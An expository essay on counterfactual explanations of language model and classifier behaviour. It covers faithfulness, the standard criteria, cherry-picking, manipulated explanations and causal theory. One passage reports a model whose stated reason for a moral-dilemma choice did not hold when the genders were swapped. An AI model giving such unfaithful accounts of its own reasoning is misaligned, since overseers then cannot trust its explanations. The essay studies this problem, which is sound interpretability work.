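# Input counterfactuals as explanations of language model behavior, and how faithful they are

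## What an input counterfactual is and what it claims

An input counterfactual is an input, different from the one a language model received, that someone offers to explain the model's output. The idea is older than language models. A customer who asks why a credit-scoring system turned down a loan might learn that the system would have approved it if the amount had been $16,000 lower. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) takes this example from earlier research on automated decisions. The answer gives the customer one change that would have led to a different decision, but it doesn't explain the scoring formula.

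A language model's input is text, and its output can be pages long, so there is far more to vary in the input and it is harder to say what counts as a different output.

### From prompt to response

The text that a user or developer gives a language model is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the response is complete. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

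P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Classification fits the same scheme. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) turn a sentiment task into the prompt *The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:* and compare the probabilities of possible next words.

The model turns the prompt into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a long vector of numbers for each token position, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to a human reader as raw numbers.

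The same prompt can yield different responses because language models sample each token. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampled token differs from the most probable one. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, but commercial services can still return different answers, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

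The simplest form of counterfactual explanation doesn't work when the same prompt can produce different outputs. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times through GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and scored the sentiment of each story with a classifier. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. So we can't say that removing "horrible" changes the sentiment from negative to positive, since another run of the unchanged prompt might do that too. The researchers could say that removing the word raised the average score above zero, though many of the stories were still negative.

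Researchers often compare behavior rates, where a behavior rate is the share of sampled responses to one prompt that show a given behavior. For example, in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the two parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, it made the error in 1 of 30.

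The standard error of a rate measured on 30 responses can reach about 9 percentage points, and that of the difference between two such rates about 13. Chance could easily produce a fall from 60% to 45%, but is extremely unlikely to produce one from 87% to 3%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing a behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 points.

A rate or an average also has to suit the purpose. Goethals and colleagues imagine a prompt that leads to toxic text in 3 or 4 percent of runs. A developer would care little about the average toxicity score and would want to know which words to remove so that toxic text almost never appears. A different measure or threshold can produce a different explanation for the same prompt, or none at all.

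### Two questions

An input counterfactual can show what change to the prompt would have changed a model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who uses a language model to assess patients. The model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg as at high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have to be different for a low-risk prediction, and the reply is a blood pressure of 110. A changed version of the actual input, such as the same patient with a blood pressure of 110, is called a counterfactual edit. If the reply is right, the model's decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the answer changes, lies somewhere between 135 and 110.

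The other question is: what context would have produced this answer? A teacher who suspects that a language model wrote a pupil's essay may wonder what the pupil typed. Here the output is known and the input is missing, and any answer is a reconstructed input. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define the task formally. For a response y, they look for a member of the set

{ x : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

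where S measures the mismatch between the responses that prompt x tends to produce and the response y, and ε is the mismatch they tolerate. The set usually has many members. "Write an essay on the causes of the French Revolution" and "Why did the French Revolution happen? Answer as an essay" could both lie behind the pupil's homework.

Researchers ask the same question about activations. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) generates texts that produce activations close to a chosen one. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write text whose activations point in a chosen direction.

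An edit is useful because it leaves most of the original input unchanged, so few things could have caused a change in the model's behavior. A single reconstructed input has no similar input to compare it to. Several reconstructed inputs are more informative because we can look at what they share. In the homework example, they share the topic of the French Revolution but not the exact wording of the request.

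The model under study can write an input counterfactual about its own answer, as in the clinician's case. A search procedure can also find one by trial, like that of Goethals and colleagues, which masks words of the prompt one at a time and then in combination until the score crosses a threshold. A second model can also supply one, either by working backwards from an output, as with Suhail and colleagues, or by proposing edits and testing them, as with Karvonen and colleagues.

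### Three claims

Suppose someone explains the programming error by saying that the model got the range wrong because the parameters were called `max` and `min`, and that it would have got it right if they had been called `a` and `b`. The speaker may be making up to three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is the effect claim, that the stated input has the stated effect. It is refuted if the error appears about as often as before when the model is run on the renamed script. The run has to be fresh because the original prediction could otherwise bias the new one, so Mayne and colleagues put the edited input into a new context window, with nothing from the earlier exchange. A reconstructed prompt can be tested by submitting it and comparing the response with the known one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues can use a single pass through the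 network to check a text written to match an activation. An input counterfactual that passes this kind of test is valid. Validity is one of five criteria for judging counterfactual explanations, alongside proximity, plausibility, actionability and multiplicity.

The stronger driver claim is that the difference named in the input counterfactual drove the original output. This claim can be false even when the edit is valid. Lowering the patient's blood pressure to 110 might well change "high risk" to "low risk" even if the original answer rested mostly on his age, because the excellent new blood pressure outweighs his age. Edits also tend to change more than their descriptions mention. Replacing `max` and `min` with `a` and `b` removes two words that suggest a range, but it also shortens the names and removes the odd order of maximum before minimum.

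An experiment can refute a driver claim by separating the named difference from the other differences that accompany it. If the behavior persists when only the named difference changes, or disappears when only the others change, that counts against the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' investigator tried other variable names and found that `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. This fits the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead the model. If the error had persisted with `multiplier` and `offset`, that explanation would have been wrong, but the result of 1 in 30 for `a` and `b` would still have been correct.

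Changing the part of a prompt that seems the obvious cause of a behavior often leaves the behavior unchanged. An early training version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. The switch of language therefore did not depend on that word, although the word may have added to other cues that were enough without it. Their search for the cause led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

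For a reconstructed input, the driver claim is that something in the reconstructed text was also in the real context and drove the model's behavior there. De Schamphelaere and colleagues call each of their generated texts a sufficient condition for driving the target direction. The wording is careful, since a text can be sufficient and still have little in common with the real context. Comparing the reconstructed text with the real context can refute the driver claim, but the teacher does not have the real context.

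The strongest claim is the process claim, that the input counterfactual describes what happened inside the network. Someone who says that the model relied on the parameter names *instead of working through the arithmetic* is making this claim, perhaps without noticing. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly avoid making it. They define an explanation as a behavioral claim that experiments on inputs can test, and exclude both the model's internal computation and the training data behind the behavior.

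Experiments on inputs alone cannot settle a claim about a model's internal process. Two networks could give the same outputs for every possible prompt, one by doing arithmetic and the other by looking up stored answers, and every counterfactual edit would have the same effect on both. Inferring process from behavior requires a further premise. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this premise the model assumption, which states that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found that many published tests of explanations rely on it, and they left open whether it is true.

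Refuting a process claim requires evidence from inside the network. A researcher might find that the network computed the range 2 to 11 correctly but a later layer overrode the result, or might alter the activations that carry the parameter names and see no change in the error rate. Such evidence belongs to mechanistic explanation, which explains a behavior by the network's parts and how they interact. However, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, better reconstruction of activations did not necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behavior.

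### Faithful, convincing, plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents "the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Read strictly, this definition concerns only the claim about the model's internal process. A slightly wider definition requires an explanation to agree with what determined the model's behavior. It also covers explanations that identify the right part of the prompt but don't describe the model's internals.

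An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether they are faithful, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need it.

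Measuring whether explanations improve users' performance does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

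*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a model gave a respectable reason for its answer but did not follow it when the input changed. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

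Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so someone who looks hard enough will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which region of the input space.

Later authors do not all use "faithfulness" in this sense. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measure it as the share of edits that flip the model's prediction, which tests only the effect claim. They add that such edits are behavioral evidence and give no direct access to the model's reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This is also a test of behavior, though it requires more than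 one successful flip.

"Plausible" is worse, because it has two unrelated meanings. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible explanation is a convincing one. In work on counterfactuals, the word often means that the changed input could really occur. Mayne, Kang and colleagues use it this way. They take their counterfactuals from real datasets, having found that an earlier method, applied to breast cancer records, produced medically inconsistent patients. A layperson might still find an explanation based on such a patient convincing. From here on, "plausible" has only the second meaning, so an input counterfactual is plausible to the degree that it is likely to occur as a real input.

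## The criteria for a good counterfactual explanation

The criteria of validity, proximity, plausibility, actionability and multiplicity come from research on automated decisions about people, where the input is a short list of facts about an applicant and the output is usually yes or no. Much of that research builds on *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposes a way to explain a decision to the person it affects without describing how the model works.

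Wachter and colleagues say such an explanation can help the applicant understand why the decision went against them, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. None of these uses requires the model's internal logic, which a layperson could hardly follow and a company might want to keep secret. Wachter and colleagues also had a legal motive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of individual decisions only in a non-binding recital, and they argued that counterfactuals could meet the regulation's requirements and go beyond them. The later AI Act does contain a right to explanation in Article 86, which, as Goethals and colleagues point out, covers decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems and significantly affect a person.

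The explanation is the solution to a minimization problem:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for a candidate input x′, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance between inputs. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the applicant's real data. Wachter and colleagues find the best x′ for one value of the weight λ, then increase λ and search again until the output is close enough to y′. The result approximates the nearest input that gets the desired output. The search uses the same gradient methods that train neural networks, so whoever computes the explanation usually needs access to the model, though the person who receives it doesn't see inside the model.

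Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They looked for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grade-point averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens, so changing the grade-point average added little to the distance. When the researchers changed only d, dividing each difference by the typical spread of that feature, the same student's grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

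### One applicant, four alternatives

A small invented model makes the criteria easier to compare. It accepts an applicant if

score + 5 × years ≥ 100

where the score runs from 0 to 100 and the years of employment from 0 to 10. Our applicant has a score of 60 and four years of employment, written (60, 4). That adds up to 80, so the model rejects the application.

To measure how far an alternative is from the applicant, we can divide each difference by the range of the feature and take the mean:

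d(x, x′) = (1/m) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / Rₖ

where m is the number of features and Rₖ is the range of feature k. This is Gower's distance, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Mayne and colleagues chose it for their tests because language models can reliably calculate it. For the alternative (70, 6), it is ½ × (10/100 + 2/10) = 0.15.

| Alternative (score, years) | Total | Distance from (60, 4) | Features changed |
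|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 4) | 100 | 0.10 | 1 |
| (70, 6) | 100 | 0.15 | 2 |
| (60, 8) | 100 | 0.20 | 1 |
| (100, 10) | 150 | 0.50 | 2 |

### Validity

All four alternatives are valid, since the model accepts each of them. For a method that produces many counterfactuals, validity is the share that succeed:

validity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′]

The term in brackets is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses this formula, and the flip rate of Kalyvas and colleagues differs only in counting any change of label as a success. Validity is the only criterion the field agrees on. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines for choosing any other single measure, and that many of the other measures contradict one another.

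Validity bears directly on faithfulness, because an invalid counterfactual is a false statement about what the model does. But validity is easy to satisfy. The alternative (100, 10) is valid because it raises both features to their maximum, which would get anyone accepted.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, a method designed to move a counterfactual no further past the boundary than necessary. They noticed that a squared penalty like Wachter's pushes the output all the way to 1, although an approval needs only a probability above 0.5. Their penalty drops to zero once the probability passes about 0.73, so larger changes don't reduce it further. But some margin is useful. Of the alternatives in the table, only (100, 10) leaves room for error. The first three lie exactly on the boundary, so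 an applicant who reached a score of 79 instead of 80 would fail again.

To apply the formula to a language model, Goethals and colleagues treat the model and the classifier that scores its responses as a single system, so f stands for both. Behavior rates then take the place of single outputs, and an edit that removes a behavior is valid when

r(x) − r(x′) ≥ δ

where r(x) is the behavior rate for prompt x and δ is a threshold, such as the 50 percentage points in the study of the animation script.

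### Proximity and sparsity

Wachter and colleagues take the preference for small changes from philosophy, where David Lewis analyzed "if" statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world. Their own distance divides each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

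A change in a feature that varies widely in the data therefore counts for less. The formula adds absolute differences instead of squares because that tends to leave most features unchanged. In the applicant's case, if we square the range-scaled differences, add them and take the root, (80, 4) is at a distance of 0.20, but (76, 4.8) is also valid and is closer, at 0.18. Squaring favors spreading a change over several features, which makes the explanation longer.

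Sparsity is the number of features that change. (60, 8) and (80, 4) tie for best on this measure, although (60, 8) is twice as far from the original input by Gower's distance. Gradient methods cannot easily minimize a count, so Mothilal and colleagues first generate a counterfactual and then undo changes where they can.

Proximity matters for faithfulness because a distant counterfactual is compatible with too many explanations. For example, (100, 10) could succeed if the model used only the score, or only the years. If (80, 4) succeeds, we know that the score alone can change the decision. If it is also the closest valid alternative, a score of 79 with four years would fail, so we know one point of the decision boundary exactly.

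Mayne and colleagues measure the shortfall as excess distance, the distance to the proposed counterfactual minus the distance to the closest valid one. For (100, 10) it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. They can calculate it because they use small tables and run the model on every possible row. The language models they tested had trouble meeting both criteria at once. Valid edits tended to be too large, and edits meant to be small tended to be invalid.

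Nobody can run a model on every possible text, so the closest valid edit of a prompt is usually unknown. Researchers can still compare edits. Kalyvas and colleagues use a measure based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other:

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Changing "The film was good" to "The film was not good" inserts four characters, including a space, and makes the text 21 characters long, so the closeness is about 0.81. "I enjoyed the movie" is much further from the original, though it expresses nearly the same opinion. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also compare embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes to represent the meaning of each text. They use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which Mayne and colleagues subtract from 1 to get a distance.

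Neither measure is computed from the model under study, so two prompts with nearly identical sentence embeddings may still differ in a detail that changes the model's output.

### Plausibility

The nearest valid input may be one that never occurs. Wachter and colleagues compare their method with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that a person can barely see but that make a classifier assign it to a different class. Under a suitable distance, the smallest such change is a counterfactual. The perturbation seems to work because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is, and that more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images. Text has the same problem, since most strings of tokens are not something a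 person would write.

One common measure of plausibility uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical data and rebuild it. If x̂′ is the rebuilt version of x′, the implausibility of x′ is the reconstruction error ‖x′ − x̂′‖². This error tends to be large when x′ has an unusual combination of features. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a version of this measure.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, add that a realistic destination isn't enough if there is no realistic way to get there. Telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary describes a person who exists, but the applicant may first need years of training. The FACE method therefore searches for a path. It treats each person in the data as a point, connects points that are close together and gives each connection a length:

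wᵢⱼ = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where p estimates how common such people are. Connections through sparsely populated regions become long. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the best route from the applicant to someone whom the model accepts with enough confidence. The user can also delete connections, such as those that would require a divorce.

Suppose that scores in our example tend to rise with experience, so that few people with four years of employment score above 65 and many with six years score around 70. Then (70, 6) is the most plausible alternative, though it is only the second closest and not the sparsest. The closest alternative, (80, 4), describes a kind of applicant the lender has rarely seen.

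For text, a language model can supply the probabilities. The plausibility of a prompt x′ with n tokens is then its average log-probability:

(1/n) Σᵢ log P(x′ᵢ | x′₁, …, x′ᵢ₋₁)

The average is needed because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. This measure favors fluent text, which is not quite the same as text that occurs in a given application. For example, a note full of hospital abbreviations may be routine in a clinic but improbable elsewhere. A fluent sentence can also describe a medically impossible patient.

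An implausible counterfactual can be as faithful as a plausible one. If an odd input changes the output, that is a fact about the model, and a developer looking for hidden triggers may want to know it. Some prompts that reliably produce a given response are unintelligible to people. However, we may learn little from such a result about ordinary inputs. Plausibility therefore affects which inputs an explanation applies to, and someone who wants to understand a model's everyday behavior has good reason to require it.

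Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can also make a model look more sensible than it is. If the nearest inputs that change the decision are absurd, a method that discards them will return a plausible one further from the original input. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead tries to change the model, by generating counterfactuals during training and using them to teach the model to respond to plausible and actionable changes.

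### Actionability

A rejected applicant can't use the information that the model would have accepted someone ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call the ability to obtain a different decision from a fixed model recourse. They look for the cheapest change that a person could make:

minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

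Here a is a change to the applicant's features, +1 is approval and A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. For example, nobody can reduce their age, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear models like the one in our example, which add up weighted features, the paper's software either finds the easiest change that leads to approval or proves that none exists. The proof is useful because a trial-and-error search that finds nothing might have missed a change that works.

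The best alternative for our applicant depends on circumstances that aren't in the model's input. Someone who needs the loan this month can't gain more years of employment, which leaves (80, 4), but someone who can't raise their score can wait four years for (60, 8).

An auditor may need to see changes that an applicant could not make. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white as well as their exam score, which revealed that the model's prediction depended on race. Requiring race to stay fixed would have hidden this dependence. Actionability therefore makes a counterfactual more useful to one particular audience but has no bearing on whether it is faithful. Ustun and colleagues state that the changes they compute do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction.

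Whether a counterfactual is actionable depends on who can change the text it varies. Users can change their own words, but the input to a commercial system often includes text they did not write. Goethals and colleagues mention company policies, database records and personal data as parts of a prompt that an explanation might vary. A developer who learns that a policy caused a toxic reply could rewrite the policy, but a customer could not, and would need an explanation in terms of their own message.

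### Multiplicity

Wachter and colleagues already recommended giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may depend on something they can't change. Mothilal and colleagues built this into the search. For a set of counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, they measure diversity by a determinant:

diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them, so it is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The pair (80, 4) and (70, 6) has a diversity of 0.24, while (80, 4) and (60, 8) have 0.41. Of the pairs that include (80, 4), the most diverse is (80, 4) and (100, 10), at 0.49, which shows why diversity can't be the only goal. DiCE minimizes the penalty for invalid results plus the average distance from the applicant minus the diversity, with adjustable weights on the distance and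 diversity. With equal weights and no penalty, the best pair is (80, 4) and (60, 8).

Proximity and diversity conflict in practice. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) compares another method with DiCE on five datasets and reports that where DiCE achieved more diversity, it was often at the expense of proximity.

Several counterfactuals can make an explanation more faithful as well as more useful. From (80, 4) alone, our applicant learns that the score matters and might conclude that the years don't. Adding (60, 8) corrects that mistake and shows that four years can replace 20 points. If the boundary is a straight line, these two points on it determine the whole rule. Mothilal and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving the counterfactuals to a simple program that gives each new input the same classification as the nearest example it has. For inputs close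 to the one being explained, the program predicted the original model's output about as accurately as LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around one input.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods for explaining single decisions produce one kind of sufficient reason. A single counterfactual can't show whether a change is necessary or only sufficient. In our example, 20 more points are sufficient for approval but not necessary, since more years would also be enough.

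For prompts, a text distance can replace d in the determinant, but rewording can then look like diversity. For example, renaming `max` and `min` as `a` and `b`, or as `p` and `q`, gives two valid edits of the animation script, but both support the same explanation.

### Hidden assumptions and untested users

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that the search for the nearest alternative involves many subjective choices, including how to scale the features, though it appears mechanical. Suppose two lenders both use our model but have different customers. If the median absolute deviations are 20 points and one year at the first lender, (80, 4) is at a distance of 1 from our applicant and (60, 8) is at a distance of 4. If they are five points and four years at the second, the distances are reversed.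 The first lender would therefore tell our applicant to raise their score, and the second would tell them to wait.

They also point out that changing one feature in real life can change others. An applicant who is advised to earn more and takes a better-paid job may be rejected again because the move resets their length of employment. People also don't learn from the explanations that a model might favor two to four years in a job over five, or that the lender might retrain the model before they reapply.

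The most serious objection about faithfulness is that a search for easy changes can conceal what mattered most. US credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose those people typically have a score of 60 and eight years of employment. Our applicant's score is then typical of that group and only the years of employment fall short, but the closest counterfactual mentions only the score. Barocas and colleagues worry that a decision could similarly depend on race while the explanation mentions savings. Wachter and colleagues had themselves cautioned that an attribute may matter even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

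Some of these objections have answers. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent by arguing that one use of a counterfactual is to find errors in an applicant's records, and such errors can be independent. They also propose that a lender honor its explanation as a promise, even if the model has changed. Showing several counterfactuals or letting applicants try out changes would help with differences in personal circumstances, though Barocas and colleagues note that enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model. They want lenders to at least disclose how they generate explanations.

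The objection about real-world actions has less force for language models, because a researcher can replace one word in a prompt without changing any others, which a loan applicant can't do with their circumstances. The scaling problem is worse, because text has no separate features to scale. A prompt edit can also hide the main influence on an answer just as easily as a loan explanation can.

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers had rarely tested whether the criteria matter to people. Of the 100 methods it reviews, 25 had been tested in a user study and only 7 in a study that compared methods. Researchers preferred close counterfactuals on intuition, but a close counterfactual can make no sense, such as a house with 2.312 rooms instead of 2. They also assumed that fewer changes are better, but in the first experiments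 to test this, people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one.

Keane and colleagues do not reject counterfactuals, and most of the user studies they found showed some benefit, usually compared with no explanation at all. They propose standard measures for comparing methods, and experiments to find out which distance metrics match human judgment. These steps would make explanations easier to use, but not necessarily more faithful.

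### Disagreement and manipulation

If several counterfactuals are valid, whoever gives the explanation can choose among them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten algorithms produced widely varying explanations for the same applicant in an Australian credit dataset. That choice can be harmless or even helpful when developers are examining their own model, but it is more worrying when a lender has something to hide.

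*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as reporting any counterfactual other than the one that ranks first under the stated procedure. In its example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would accept her if she were a man and earned €28,000, or if she were 31, had a permanent job and earned €26,000. A lender committed to sparsity should report the first counterfactual, which changes two features rather than three and exposes the role of gender. But the second is slightly closer by Euclidean distance on scaled features, at 1.025 against 1.044. A lender who looks at the results before announcing a criterion can therefore choose distance, report the counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged, and still appear principled.

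Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking is difficult for an auditor to detect, even with full access to the procedure. Reasonable differences in method often changed the quality of the explanations more than cherry-picking did, so the cherry-picked ones did not stand out. Because detection afterwards is so unreliable, they recommend that providers follow standardized, reproducible procedures with limits on their choices.

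A model can also be trained to produce misleading counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data so that the usual searches found counterfactuals requiring similar amounts of change for a favored group and a protected one. An auditor would conclude that the model treats the groups alike. But after a tiny, prearranged change to the favored group's data, the same searches found counterfactuals for that group that were 2 to 20 times closer. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to produce a closer counterfactual.

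The trick exploits how these methods search. They start at the applicant and move step by step toward a lower value of the formula, so they can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but far from the best. Slack and colleagues trained the models so that the search would stop at such solutions. A counterfactual found this way is not the closest one, but it is still valid, so rerunning the model on it would not reveal the problem.

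Defenders of counterfactuals can point out that the attack targets one family of search methods. The exact solver of Ustun and colleagues does not search step by step, so the attack would not work on it, although the solver handles only linear models. For the vulnerable methods, Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from randomly altered points, restricting the features it may change and using simpler models all made the results more robust. The method in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* also gave more similar sets of counterfactuals than DiCE did when the input changed slightly.

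Someone explaining a language model's answer has far more freedom than a lender explaining a decision based on four features. They can choose which edits to try, how to measure distance, which behavior to track and how large a shift counts as a change, and they can try hundreds of edits before reporting one. If they make these choices before seeing any results and report the edits that failed, readers can at least tell whether the successful edit was typical or the only one of many that worked.

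## What a changed input can show about the cause of an output

An edit to the input can change the output in every new run and still not identify what caused the original output. Whether it does depends partly on what we mean by a cause. The two most relevant philosophical accounts of causation are David Lewis's and James Woodward's.

### Lewis and Woodward

In Lewis's account, "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarizes Lewis's notion of closeness as keeping the laws of nature and matching the particular facts of the real world for as long as possible. Lewis admitted that this notion was the weak point of his theory.

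*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) quotes Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which combines two counterfactual statements. An event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

If E is a model's output and C is the presence of something in the prompt, we can test what happens in the closest world without C. We change one word, keep the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt the same, and run the model again. A historian can't do this to find out whether a war would have broken out without an assassination. But it's still unclear which change is the closest. If the parameter in the animation script had not been named `max`, it might have been named `a` or `upper`, and of these two only `a` suppressed the error.

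Woodward's interventionist account requires us to specify the alternatives. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. An explanation describes how Y would differ if X took other values, and the more such cases it covers, the better it is. For the script, X could be whether the parameter names suggest a range. Then `max`, `min`, `upper` and `lower` all give X one value, and `multiplier` and `offset` give it the other.

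A single valid edit is enough to show that the output depended on the difference between two particular texts, which is a causal claim in Lewis's sense. A claim in Woodward's sense, that some feature we can describe made the difference, requires more evidence. For a language model, "the output" in both claims usually means the behavior rate.

### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a model answers an English message in French, and the message contains a Paris address and the signature "Amélie". Suppose we then remove only the address, then only the signature, then both, and sample 30 responses each time.

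| Address | Signature | Replies in French |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 30/30 |
| removed | present | 29/30 |
| present | removed | 28/30 |
| removed | removed | 2/30 |

Either cue alone is enough to produce French almost every time. Removing only the address therefore leads to just one fewer French reply, and removing only the signature leads to two fewer, differences that could easily be chance. Someone who tried only these two edits would wrongly conclude that neither cue matters.

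Mueller illustrates the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The shattering doesn't depend on either throw, because the other would have been enough, but it would be odd to conclude that neither broke the bottle. Lewis accepted that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

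An explanation that names both cues is valid, but it doesn't show how they work together. Removing both would also lower the count from 30 to 2 if only the address mattered, or if the model needed both cues. The two middle rows rule out these possibilities. Removing the address alone would have caused the same drop if only the address mattered, and removing either cue would have caused it if the model needed both.

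Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a suspected cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. The advice is about parts of a network, but it also works for prompts. Adding the address to the message with neither cue raises the count from 2 to 28, and adding the signature instead raises it to 29. Testing every combination is difficult because ten possible cues give 1,024 versions of the prompt, or 30,720 runs at 30 responses each.

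Some causes look redundant only because of how their effect is measured. Mueller notes that causes in neural networks often add up, each making a detectable contribution, but a behavior rate near 100% can hide this. Suppose the log-odds of a French reply, log(p/(1 − p)), are −2.6 with neither cue, and each cue adds 6. The log-odds are then 3.4 with one cue and 9.4 with both, so the three rates are about 7%, 97% and 99.99%. Thirty responses are too few to distinguish the last two rates, but someone who can read the model's probabilities directly would see that the second cue still has an effect.

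The model might instead use the address whenever there is one and the signature only when there isn't. The address alone would then have caused the original reply, as if Suzy's rock had hit first, but edits to the prompt couldn't detect this because the four counts would be the same. Mueller reports that researchers had already found such backup mechanisms inside language models, but nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large one. Distinguishing a backup mechanism from simultaneous causes requires measurements inside the network, such as activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

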